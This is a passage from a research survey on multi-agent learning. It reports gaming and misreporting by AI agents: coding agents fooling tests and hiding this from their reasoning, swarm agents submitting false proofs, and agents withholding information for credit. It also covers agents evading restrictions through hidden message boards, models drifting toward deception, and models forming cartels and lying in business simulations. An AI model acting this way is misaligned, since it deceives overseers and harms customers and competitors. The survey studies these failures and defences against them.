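An optimistic learner assumes that the latest change in its feedback will continue. In the xy game, each agent replaces the other's current value with twice that value minus the previous one:

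- new x = x + η(2y − previous y)
- new y = y − η(2x − previous x)

With η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium now halves in about 137 steps, whereas ordinary steps doubled it in 139. Each agent responds to where the other is heading, so the agents spiral inward instead of outward. Halving the step size makes them approach equilibrium about four times more slowly.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that optimistic versions of follow the regularised leader converge in harmonic games with any number of agents. The step size can stay constant if it is small enough, but the game has to meet a mild technical condition. After t steps, their bound on the remaining distance is proportional to

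e^(−γη²t)

The constant γ depends on the game. Earlier proofs of such a rate covered only two-player zero-sum games, and assumed a single equilibrium.

If γ is tiny, convergence can take an extremely long time. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that optimistic multiplicative weights has no speed guarantee that holds across all two-player zero-sum games. According to *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025), this result holds even when each agent has only two actions. Optimistic gradient methods do have a general guarantee that the gap to equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. Further modifications improve the rate to 1/T.

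Cai and colleagues found another way to get a rate of 1/T. Each agent runs an ordinary learning method in the background but plays the average of all the strategies the method has proposed so far. Payoffs in the games they consider are linear in the other agents' joint strategy, so each agent can work out from two successive rounds what feedback the background method would have received. The averages converge, and because the agents play them, their actual behaviour converges too.

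### Regularisation and shrinking steps

Follow the regularised leader applies its penalty once, against a total that keeps growing. A different remedy puts a penalty in every round's reward, which continually pulls the agent towards a default. In the xy game, a pull of strength μ towards zero changes the first agent's step to

new x = x + η(y − μx)

and the second agent's step in the same way. With both η and μ at 0.1, the distance halves in about 139 steps. If μ is less than about half of η, the agents spiral outwards again.

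The pull changes the game slightly, so the agents can settle away from the original equilibrium. In matching pennies they don't, because the default and the equilibrium coincide, but if the payoff were (x − 0.5)y, they would settle at about x = 0.495 and y = 0.05 instead of 0.5 and 0. A weaker pull reduces this error but slows convergence. Cai and colleagues explain that if a designer sets the strength for a planned number of rounds, T, the gap is roughly 1/T, but this guarantee applies only to the last round. If the pull fades gradually, the guarantee covers every round, but the gap shrinks much more slowly, at a rate of T^(−1/4).

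Shrinking the learning steps over time is the usual way to achieve low regret, but it does not make the agents settle at the equilibrium of the xy game. Each step of size η multiplies their distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), which is greater than 1 however small η is. If the step in round t is 1/√t, the distance after 10,000 rounds is 100 times the original. With steps of 1/t, the distance levels off at about 1.9 times the original, and the agents circle ever more slowly.

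In the server example, smaller steps do help, because the agents there over-correct. But the benefit may take a long time to appear. If ε is 1/√t and the agents learn from unscaled waiting times, 100 agents reach the safe range after about 650 rounds, and 10,000 agents reach it after more than six million. Chotibut and colleagues point out that the system can stay chaotic forever if the population grows fast enough as the steps shrink.

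### Limited feedback and neural networks

The rates above assume that agents see what every action would have earned. An agent that sees only the payoff of the action it took learns more slowly. In this setting, the method of Cai and colleagues guarantees a rate of about T^(−1/5), so cutting the gap to a tenth takes up to 100,000 times as many rounds. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) gives a rate of about T^(−1/4) for a class of two-player zero-sum problems, which reduces the factor to 10,000. These guarantees also require every agent to use the prescribed method, which a designer can't enforce when other people own the agents.

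None of these convergence proofs covers agents that use neural networks. Changing one weight can alter the agent's behaviour in many situations at once, so payoffs do not depend on the weights in the simple way the proofs assume. However, *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) proved that simple gradient learning also cycles in a large class of more complicated zero-sum games with irregular payoffs.

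Positive results beyond simple repeated games remain narrow. Lazarsfeld and colleagues cite a 2025 proof of fast last-iterate convergence for two opposing agents that control a changing system, but it applies only when the system follows linear equations with quadratic costs and the agents take turns learning.

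## How do agents game the signal, and how does gaming spread?

A group of agents can settle quickly and steadily on behaviour that raises the measured score without doing the work. Suppose the agents in the server example could also discard their jobs. G, which is −(n1² + n2²), would then be highest when both servers were empty. A difference reward would not help, because it is calculated from G and so includes any mistake the designer made in choosing G. At a 50/50 split, each agent's difference reward is −99, but an agent that discards its job gets 0, because removing that agent would not change G.

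This is reward gaming, which much of the literature calls reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to the information that a score leaves out. A valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same mark, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. Their survey sorts the exploits by what the agent takes advantage of:

- surface features that tend to go with high marks, such as length or a flattering tone
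- checks that cover only the final answer, so that a guess with invented working passes
- the blind spots of the person or program that gives the marks
- the tests, logs and tools that the measurement depends on

They hypothesize that agents will move down this list as they become more capable, but this has not been measured.

In a multi-agent system, agents can also game the rule that divides credit among them. An agent can gain this way even if the designer measures the team's result perfectly.

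### A perfect score without the teamwork

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* describes a team of two agents that raised its score by making its intended teamwork unnecessary. Each agent chooses from a list of options, one of which is unsafe. Only its partner can identify the unsafe option, by paying for a query, and the partner can then post a warning.

An automatic prompt optimiser rewrote the instructions for teams using Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta. Their success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, and their use of queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The experimenters had designed the tasks so that the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. The new instructions relied on this pattern, so the agents no longer needed warnings. Success fell to 12.5% when the experimenters removed the pattern and to zero when they reversed it.

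The agents had chosen safe options, which the score measured correctly, and they had not tampered with anything. But an operator who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that the agents had learned to warn each other.

### Earning more credit by helping less

Suppose one agent in a team discovers where an important file is. If it tells the others, the team scores 10. To calculate the difference reward, the designer reruns the rest of the task without this agent. The others already know where the file is, so they score 8.

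If the agent instead keeps the file's location to itself and fetches the file whenever somebody asks, the team loses a little time and scores 9. Without the agent, the others have to search for the file and score only 4.

| | Agent shares the location | Agent withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| System score G | 10 | 9 |
| Score without the agent | 8 | 4 |
| Difference reward | 2 | 5 |

Withholding the information makes the team worse off, lowering G by 1, but raises the agent's reward from 2 to 5. The reward rises because it is G minus the score the team would get without the agent, and that score falls by 4. The guarantee in section 2 holds only if the agent's action can't change that score. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* sets the same condition for its method, CCPO.

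The designer can restore the condition by rerunning the whole task without the agent or anything it told the others. The others then score 4 whether the agent shares or withholds, so the agent earns 6 for sharing and 5 for withholding. The gap of 1 matches the gap in G. However, a full rerun takes more computation than a partial one, and the designer has to find everything the agent influenced.

CCPO's team of a Thinker and a Solver meets the condition (see section 4), but the proof covers one run at a time, with the Solver's weights fixed. If teammates carried memories from one task to the next, an agent could keep their solo scores low, and so its own credit high, by never explaining its methods to them.

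### When agents judge each other's contributions

The CCPO paper also tests a method called SEPO, which assigns credit partly from the agents' own ratings. A program marks the team's answer as right (+1) or wrong (−1). Each agent then scores its own contribution and its partner's, and SEPO turns these scores into shares. A larger share raises an agent's reward if the answer was right and lowers it if the answer was wrong, by at most 0.2 either way.

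SEPO has a setting that compares the share of credit an agent claims in each run with its average share over several runs on the same question. Under this setting, an agent gains nothing by claiming the same large share every time. But an agent that can tell when the answer is probably right could claim more credit in those runs and pass the blame to its partner in the others. It would then earn extra reward for judging answers well, even if it did nothing to improve them.

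The limit of 0.2 also gives less protection than it seems to, because training methods such as GRPO commonly divide rewards by their spread over the runs on one question. If the team gets every run right, the rewards differ only because of the agents' opinions, and the division enlarges those differences to full size. The paper claims no guarantee for SEPO. In three comparisons on MATH500, SEPO scored between 0 and 1.4 points higher than a shared reward, but accuracy figures don't measure whether the agents judged each other honestly.

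In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson predicts that if AI companies train agents according to how much each seems to have contributed, the agents will free-ride and falsely claim credit. He also expects them to disguise their work so that others can't build on it, for example in automated research where every agent can see the others' changes to the code. He argues that adding a language model to watch for this would not solve the problem, because training would still reward the agents for doing it more subtly.

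Anderson predicts this but reports no experiment that tests it. Whether he is right about free-riding depends on how the designer measures contributions. CCPO gives no credit to an agent whose removal changes nothing, which should discourage free-riding. A judge that reads the team's written record is easier to mislead, because an idle agent can make its work sound impressive.

Another experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* gives better evidence that some models stop helping when their own share of the benefit is too small. A query made the team succeed, which was worth 1 point in total. The agent that made the query lost, say, 0.1 points and gave up another 0.35 it could have earned from its own work. The team therefore gained from every query, but the agent gained only if it received more than 45% of the point.

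The experimenters repeated this with nine query costs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never made the query just below the break-even share and always made it just above. Claude Opus 4.8 made 14.8% of the queries just below that share and all of them just above. Claude Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its payoff. All three models correctly identified the more profitable action when asked, so the differences don't come from poor arithmetic. However, the models were responding to payoffs in a prompt and had not been through the kind of training that Anderson describes.

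### Coding agents that learned to fool a test

Gaming can begin with one agent and spread to others through the work they share. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta and Duke University studied this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). They first trained four open-weight models on hard programming problems, rewarding them for passing automated tests. However, submitted code could interfere with the tests and pass without solving the problem.

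Hu and colleagues knew of three ways to do this and wrote a stricter test program that blocked all three. Its results never entered the reward, so they served as an audit score (see section 10). A submission counted as gamed only if it contained one of the three methods, passed the ordinary tests and failed the strict ones. The researchers inspected 400 submissions that counted as gamed and agreed with every label. The definition leaves out other tricks that some of the models also used, such as storing the expected answers.

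In one version of the training, the prompt described the weaknesses. All four models learned to exploit them, even when the prompt forbade it. The prohibition only delayed the behaviour and made it somewhat less common.

In the other version, the models were first trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described the weaknesses and called exploiting them misaligned. The prompts during reinforcement learning didn't mention reward gaming, but all four models again learned to game the reward. The models based on Llama and Gemma almost never revealed this in their written reasoning, while those based on Qwen hid or disguised it about 30% of the time.

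The rest of the study used two of these trained models as source agents. The one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B usually put its exploit in a separate supporting file, while the one based on Gemma 3 12B usually submitted the exploit in place of a solution.

### From one agent to another

Hu and colleagues then gave 163 new problems to agents based on fourteen other models. Before writing any code, each agent read three, five or ten of a source agent's submissions to different problems. The prompt described each submission as the team's earlier work and as having passed the tests.

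After ten examples from the Qwen source, seven of the fourteen models gamed fewer than 1% of their submissions, while three gamed more than 75%. The Gemma source had less influence, and the highest rate was 28%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen source's supporting files looked like reusable test equipment, whereas the Gemma source's exploit looked unrelated to the problem.

Source agents that had only read the documents, or had only gone through reinforcement learning, caused almost no gaming in other agents (2.1% at most).

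They also tested what happened after a failure. If an agent's first submission failed, it received the error report and could try again for up to eight rounds. In a third experiment, the source agent wrote plans instead of code, and another agent carried them out. The planner could revise its plan after each failure, and the coder had up to 16 attempts. The table gives gaming rates for eight of the models with the Qwen source, in percent:

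| Model | First submission, after ten examples | Later submissions, after a failure | Following the source's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 24.9 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 19.2 | 13.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 44.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 17.9 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 80.6 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 8.7 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4 | 59.9 | 5.9 |
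| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 40.9 |

A low rate of copying the exploit on the first submission can therefore be misleading. GPT-5.5 almost never copied it on the first attempt, but later did so in about a quarter of the problems where that attempt failed. Llama 3.3 rarely copied it from the source's code, but often followed a plan that recommended it. With an ordinary planner, no model's rate exceeded 1%.

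The columns are not directly comparable because the middle one covers only problems where the first attempt failed, which excludes those an agent had already passed by gaming. This may explain the lower figure for Claude Opus 4.7. The rates after failure also varied a lot between repeated runs.

The examples and error reports in the prompts were enough to change the fourteen models' behaviour during these tests, without any retraining. Pan, Jones and colleagues, whose work Hu and colleagues cite, had already found in 2024 that feedback loops can lead a language model to game its reward without any change to its weights.

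*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games and found that models that kept their memory from one game to the next tended to repeat gaming the signal once they had started. Harder tasks generally led to more gaming. Instructions to obey the rules reduced it but did not eliminate it.

When Hu and colleagues gave teams of agents a shared memory of past submissions and test results, Claude Opus 4.7 gamed 28.7% of its submissions and Qwen3-235B gamed 16.0%.

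### When does gaming grow?

In another experiment, the source agent supplied examples only at the beginning. Each agent's passing submissions then became the next agent's examples, over six steps with the same underlying model at every step. On the full set of problems, legitimate solutions generally diluted the gamed ones. Hu and colleagues then used only problems that the model could solve legitimately at most half the time. Gaming persisted in several of these chains and increased in the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains that started from the Gemma source.

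Later agents embedded the exploit in otherwise normal code and added comments to justify it. These justifications became more common and more persuasive with each step. Qwen3-235B gamed 87.1% of its submissions when given ten examples from the sixth step, compared with 15.6% when given ten from the original source.

Hu and colleagues derived a propagation factor that determines whether a small amount of gaming grows or dies out:

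R = kθ₁ / u₀

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ₁ is the probability that an agent games the test after seeing exactly one gamed example, and u₀ is the probability that it passes without gaming when it sees no gamed examples. Gaming grows if R is above 1 and declines if R is below 1.

Suppose 2% of the shared submissions are gamed, k is 5 and θ₁ is 0.06. About 10% of attempts then include a gamed example. Of these, 6% produce a new gamed submission, which is 0.6% of all attempts. The next step depends on how many other submissions pass:

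- If u₀ is 0.2, about 20% of attempts pass without gaming. Gamed submissions make up 0.6 out of every 20.6 passes, or about 3%. R is 1.5, and gaming has grown from 2% to 3%.
- If u₀ is 0.6, gamed submissions make up 0.6 out of every 60.6 passes, or about 1%. R is 0.5, and gaming has halved.

The agents are equally willing to copy an exploit in both cases. With u₀ at 0.2, gaming spreads because there are too few legitimate passes to dilute it. This is one reason to expect more gaming on hard tasks.

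The formula assumes that the system picks examples at random, that agents respond the same way at every step, and that they never game the test without seeing an example. It also applies only while gaming is rare. Even with R below 1, gaming can grow if it starts at a higher level, for instance if seeing three gamed examples makes an agent much more likely to game than seeing one.

Chance also matters when numbers are small. If each attempt has a 0.6% probability of producing a gamed submission, an agent that makes 163 attempts has a 37% chance of producing none. The exploit would then disappear from the chain even if R were 1.5.

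For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the gamed example included a justification, and below 1 when it didn't. So the justifying comments were an important part of what spread.

The dilution effect was tested directly by adding legitimate solutions to the pool the examples came from. The formula predicted that gaming would stop growing once legitimate solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. Gaming grew with no added solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. These results agree well with the prediction, but they come from one model with three runs per setting.

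### Gaming changes who gets the work

Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns each task to one of the others. Hu and colleagues gave the orchestrator a choice between a source agent and three ordinary coders. The orchestrator could see each coder's earlier submissions, pass rate, and nominal size and cost. Several of the orchestrator models tested chose the source agent more often than they chose its underlying model without the gaming training. Some did so even without seeing size or cost.

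The orchestrators did not need to game the signal themselves. False passes improved the source agent's record, which brought it more tasks. If agents also learn from each other's submissions, those extra tasks expose other agents to more gamed examples. This is positive feedback, as in section 1.

Combining several agents' work offers some protection against gaming. In another test, an agent read four candidate solutions and their test results, then wrote the team's final version. When at least one ordinary coder had also passed the tests, fewer than 1% of the final versions were gamed. When only the source agent had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a gamed version in 23% of cases with the Qwen source and 43% with the Gemma source. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 34% and 13% of cases, respectively, and several models never did.

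### Review catches gaming but rejects good work

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of review in the experiment where the source agent wrote plans. In one, they asked each coder to check, before submitting, whether its code solved the problem or only passed the tests. This reduced gaming in every model tested, but most models still gamed the tests sometimes. A model may not judge its own work reliably. In a separate probe, a trained model correctly identified the exploits as cheating when asked about them in general, but often described them as safeguards when asked about using them itself.

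The alternative was a separate verifier agent that accepted or rejected each submission. Verifiers blocked most gamed submissions, but most verifiers let more through when told that the code had passed all its tests, so the corrupted test results also weakened the review.

When the planner and coder tried again using the verifier's criticism, the team delivered fewer gamed submissions with every verifier, and in several cases none or almost none. But the strictest verifiers rejected some genuine solutions.

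These errors matter for whether gaming spreads. If a verifier checks every submission before others can see it, the propagation factor becomes

R × (share of gamed submissions accepted ÷ share of other passing submissions accepted)

If R is 1.5, a verifier that accepts 30% of gamed submissions and 90% of legitimate ones reduces R to 0.5. A verifier that rejects half of all submissions, whether gamed or legitimate, leaves R at 1.5 because it removes the same share of each. To stop the growth at this R, the verifier has to accept gamed submissions at less than two thirds of the rate at which it accepts legitimate ones.

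The study covers only Python programming and three related exploits, and its source agents came from training designed to produce gaming. It shows how gaming spreads once it exists, but not how often ordinary training would produce such agents.

### One hundred agents and 71 conjectures

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a September 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, describes an exploit that nobody planted. As Clark describes the experiment in *Import AI 472*, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved problems. A program checked their proofs and added every accepted one to a library that all the agents could read. The agents could also message each other privately or on a public board. Their instructions forbade cheating and said that any agent that tried it would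 receive no credit.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 of the 71 problems properly. One agent then found a flaw in the checking program. Its false proofs entered the library, where other agents studied and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the system listed the remaining 34 problems as solved. The measured success rate was 100%, but the agents had properly solved only 52% of the problems.

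The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and raised objections |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working without noticing |

The rules gave some agents a reason to switch to cheating. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the first accepted submission closed a problem permanently, so an agent could spend a long time on a real proof and earn nothing because another agent had already submitted a false one. Some also saw that other agents were getting credit for cheating and concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff.

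These conditions fit Hu and colleagues' model. Once the agents had solved the easier problems, few legitimate proofs were left to dilute the false ones, and every agent could see each false proof in the library. The closing rule made this worse by removing the problems that agents could still have solved legitimately.

A single run can show that such a collapse is possible, but not how common it is. The 100 agents all read the same library and competed for the same problems, so they don't count as 100 independent observations. If a whistleblower had found the flaw first, the shares could have been very different. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke. But the published percentages describe one population of agents that all used the same model under the same rules.

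The headline figure of 14% also understates how often agents cheated when they had the choice, because it includes the 62% who never noticed the flaw. Of the 38 agents who noticed it, 14 (37%) used it.

### Why the whistleblowers failed

The whistleblowers correctly identified the problem. Some audited the library and sent private warnings. Others posted public warnings, stopped work in protest or demanded that the organisers reopen the affected problems. Several submitted technical fixes, as did some of the agents that had cheated.

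None of this stopped the false proofs. The agents had a channel for complaints, but nobody read it during the run. They also had no way to challenge an accepted proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. The checking program kept giving credit, and the problems ran out in less than half an hour.

Peer reporting therefore detected gaming, but the reports did not affect the reward. If an operator had been reading the complaints, they could have paused the scoring at the first credible one while a person checked the library. Section 10 discusses such measures, including penalties.

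The researchers argue against cutting off communication in response to such incidents. The library and message board spread the exploit, but they also let honest agents discover it and warn others. As The Indian Express reports, the paper recommends giving agents attractive channels that people can monitor, because agents without them may create hidden ones.

Two incidents give this concern some support. Clark describes about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task allowed them to read the web but not to write on it, yet they found a way to post and used the wiki to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI agents coordinated through a hidden message board, and according to Anderson, at least one justified continuing on the grounds that its peers were doing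 the same.

Agents' reports also need checking. If one agent's credit rises when a teammate's falls, as it can under SEPO, the agent can gain credit by falsely accusing the teammate.

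## Why do local objectives drift away from the system's goal?

A system can also fail when no agent games its rewards, if the local rewards don't fully match the system's goal. Some mismatch often exists from the start, and in objective drift it grows over time.

In Braess's paradox, described by the German mathematician Dietrich Braess in 1968, the gap between local objectives and the system's goal does no harm until the system changes. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination, through either town A or town B. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

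The authorities then open a link from A to B that takes no time to cross, so a driver can use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. A narrow road takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, while a wide road takes 45. Everyone therefore uses both narrow roads, and the trip takes 80 minutes. A driver who returned to an old route would need 85.

Each driver's local reward is minus their own travel time, which leaves out the delay they cause to others. Before the link opened, this omission didn't matter, because a driver who moved to the quieter route also reduced the total. Afterwards it matters more with every driver who switches to the link:

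| Drivers using the link | Average trip (minutes) | Time a switching driver saves | Delay the switch adds for others, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 25 | 20 |
| 500 | 64.7 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 1,000 | 65.0 | 20 | 25 |
| 4,000 | 80.0 | 5 | 40 |

The first 500 switches help both the driver and the group. The other 3,500 help the driver and harm the group.

A difference reward would also penalize drivers for the delay they add, so switching would stop at about 500 drivers. Their trips would take 45 minutes and the others' 67.5, so drivers who cared only about their own trip would start switching again. *Collective Intelligence and Braess' Paradox* (Tumer and Wolpert, 2000) tested rewards of this kind in a simulated communication network. When each router sent its traffic along the path that was best for that traffic, adding capacity could make the whole network perform worse. Routers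 that learned from rewards designed to account for their side effects avoided the paradox, although they had less information.

### How the gap grows

In the Braess network, the local reward agreed with the total at first, but the drivers' choices moved the system into states where it didn't. A designer who checked the reward with 200 drivers on the link would have approved it.

Suppose a designer tests a local reward before training and finds that it agrees with G on 95% of an agent's possible changes (the alignment measure from section 2). Training then moves the agents into states where the two agree on only 60%. Of every 100 changes that raise the local reward, about 95 also raise G at the start of training, but only about 60 do at the end. If each helpful change adds one unit to G and each harmful one subtracts two, 100 changes raise G by 85 units at the start and lower it by 20 at the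 end. The local reward rises throughout, so a designer who tracks only that reward will think the system is still improving.

A measurement can also stop reflecting what it was chosen to measure because other agents adapt. Suppose server 1 works twice as fast as server 2, and the designer pays the servers' owners for short waits, to encourage fast machines. While the agents choose servers at random, each server gets 50 jobs, and the waits are 25 units on server 1 and 50 on server 2. As the agents learn, they move to server 1 until it has about 67 jobs and both waits are about 33 units. Both owners now earn the same, although server 1 is still twice as fast.

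Selection can widen the gap even if no individual agent changes. Suppose the designer repeatedly copies agents in proportion to their local reward, and 1% of them initially have a habit that harms the system but raises their own reward by 10%. After 49 rounds, more than half the agents have the habit. A single agent can also drift toward such habits if it keeps a record of what scored well and consults it later.

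### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested selection by an audience. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 real products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. Training worked like this:

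1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, comment on the messages and choose one.
3. The training algorithm makes the winning message more likely. In a second version, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.

The prompts told the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of messages with each, and the two figures after training are for the two versions:

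| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.4, 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4, 2.6 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7 | 30.0, 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5, 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.0, 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4, 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2, 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.0, 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6, 5.5 |

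The rate rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but most of the increases were small. The paper's abstract reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. It pairs this with a 6.3% increase in sales, but that gain came from the other version of the training. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

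Success and harm did not always rise together either. Qwen's sales pitches won barely more than half of their contests against the untrained model, yet misrepresentation rose by 40% to 57% in relative terms. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Fine-tuning of any kind may cause some of the change. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would show how much the audience's choices contributed.

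A simulated audience may also have different tastes from a real one. El and Zou tested this by asking people to choose between sales pitches from trained and untrained versions of Llama. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation, so the simulation predicted what people found persuasive, at least in this task. It is less informative about honesty, because the simulated customers saw only the pitches and could not check them. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims.

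A repeat of the experiment described audience members by age, sex, education, income and where they lived instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation rose again, by a relative 18% on average, and so did populism, by 19%. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou's experiment supports the claim that selection by an audience can reward harmful content. It does not establish the race to the bottom between competitors that they describe, because both messages in each training contest came from the same model and no rival was learning to respond. They suggest checking for harmful behaviour during training, but they did not test any remedy. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their election data, though they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

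### Agents that improve themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from their own work. One of them, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, went through a set of programming tasks three times and wrote down strategies to reuse. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The programming tasks gave no credit for refusing, so nothing in the process protected that behaviour. But filling the prompt with any coding advice might also make a model less likely to refuse requests for code.

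In a simulated customer service job, an agent kept a record of its actions and the customers' ratings. Its behaviour stayed stable for the first 50 rounds. The agent then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. By round 60, its score on ten test requests had collapsed. This is a clear example of drift through memory, though it comes from one kind of job and a small test.

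Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 artificial histories in which a questionable action had usually earned good feedback. In one case, a medical agent with such a history told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The seven models followed the bad pattern in 71.8% of cases on average, and never behaved unsafely without the histories. Because the histories were artificial, this result shows how readily a model follows a misleading record, but not how often an agent would accumulate one in practice.

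Models that invented coding problems and trained on their own solutions drifted more gradually, becoming steadily less safe over 200 training steps even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful.

The experiment closest to tuning a team used AFlow, a program that rearranges a workflow of language-model calls to raise its score on coding tasks. It started with a single call. After 20 rounds, the best workflow produced three answers independently and combined them with another call. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which is sensible for ordinary programming but selects the most complete attack when the request is for malicious software. The workflow's score covered only ordinary tasks, so nobody had checked that preference on harmful requests.

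Reused tools can fail for the same reason. One agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. It later applied the tool to medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

The remedies were simple and only partly effective:

- Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, and to decide for itself, raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%.
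- The same kind of instruction reduced bad decisions in the artificial histories from 71.8% to 51.4%.
- Further safety training raised one self-trained model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.
- A safety instruction for the workflow's final step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%.

Shao and colleagues also proposed scanning new tools for weaknesses and checking them again before each reuse, but did not test this.

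### When the score is a bank balance

Studies by El and Zou and by Shao and colleagues compared agents before and after they learned from feedback. Much of the other evidence comes from agents whose goal stayed the same throughout the test, so it is harder to tell whether they drifted or just followed the goal they were given.

Vending-Bench 2, a simulation from Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business. The final bank balance is the only score, according to TechFeed. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three earlier Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. These tactics can raise the balance, so the score was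 accurate, but it left out the interests of customers and competitors.

Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this conduct to training in business tasks and training to resist adversarial agents. He writes that the behaviour disappeared after Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training. Andon Labs, which ran the simulation, found however that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and no longer lied or tried to gain power over competitors.

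Opus 4.8 was also easier to exploit. It paid fraudulent suppliers about 30 times as much as Opus 4.7 did, and honest ones about twice as much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, before safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 to attacks such as instructions hidden in the text it reads. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, considers the missing training the likely cause. If so, the same training that protected the agents from exploitation also taught them to exploit others, and a designer would have to find a way to keep the protection without the exploitation.

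The two models also differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment. Opus 4.8 earned more when it reasoned less, so some of the lost profit had a different cause. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory and made it forget earlier events.

The improvement did not carry over to every later model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 negotiated deceptively, as earlier models had, including by lying to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer. In another of the company's business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

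The agents may simply have been following instructions. Claude World, a fan site, quotes a prompt that told the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. *Andon Labs*, a web page summarising the company's tests for Anthropic, describes an Arena prompt that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Opus 4.8 also often recognised that it was in a simulation. When it declined to collude, it seemed more worried about a penalty than about the ethics. A company would probably give its agents milder instructions, so the rates of misconduct in these tests can't be applied to ordinary business.

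But instructions don't explain why models behaved differently in the same contest. When Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Models also didn't need to treat customers harshly to succeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that over six Arena runs, Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

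### Harm from the group as a whole

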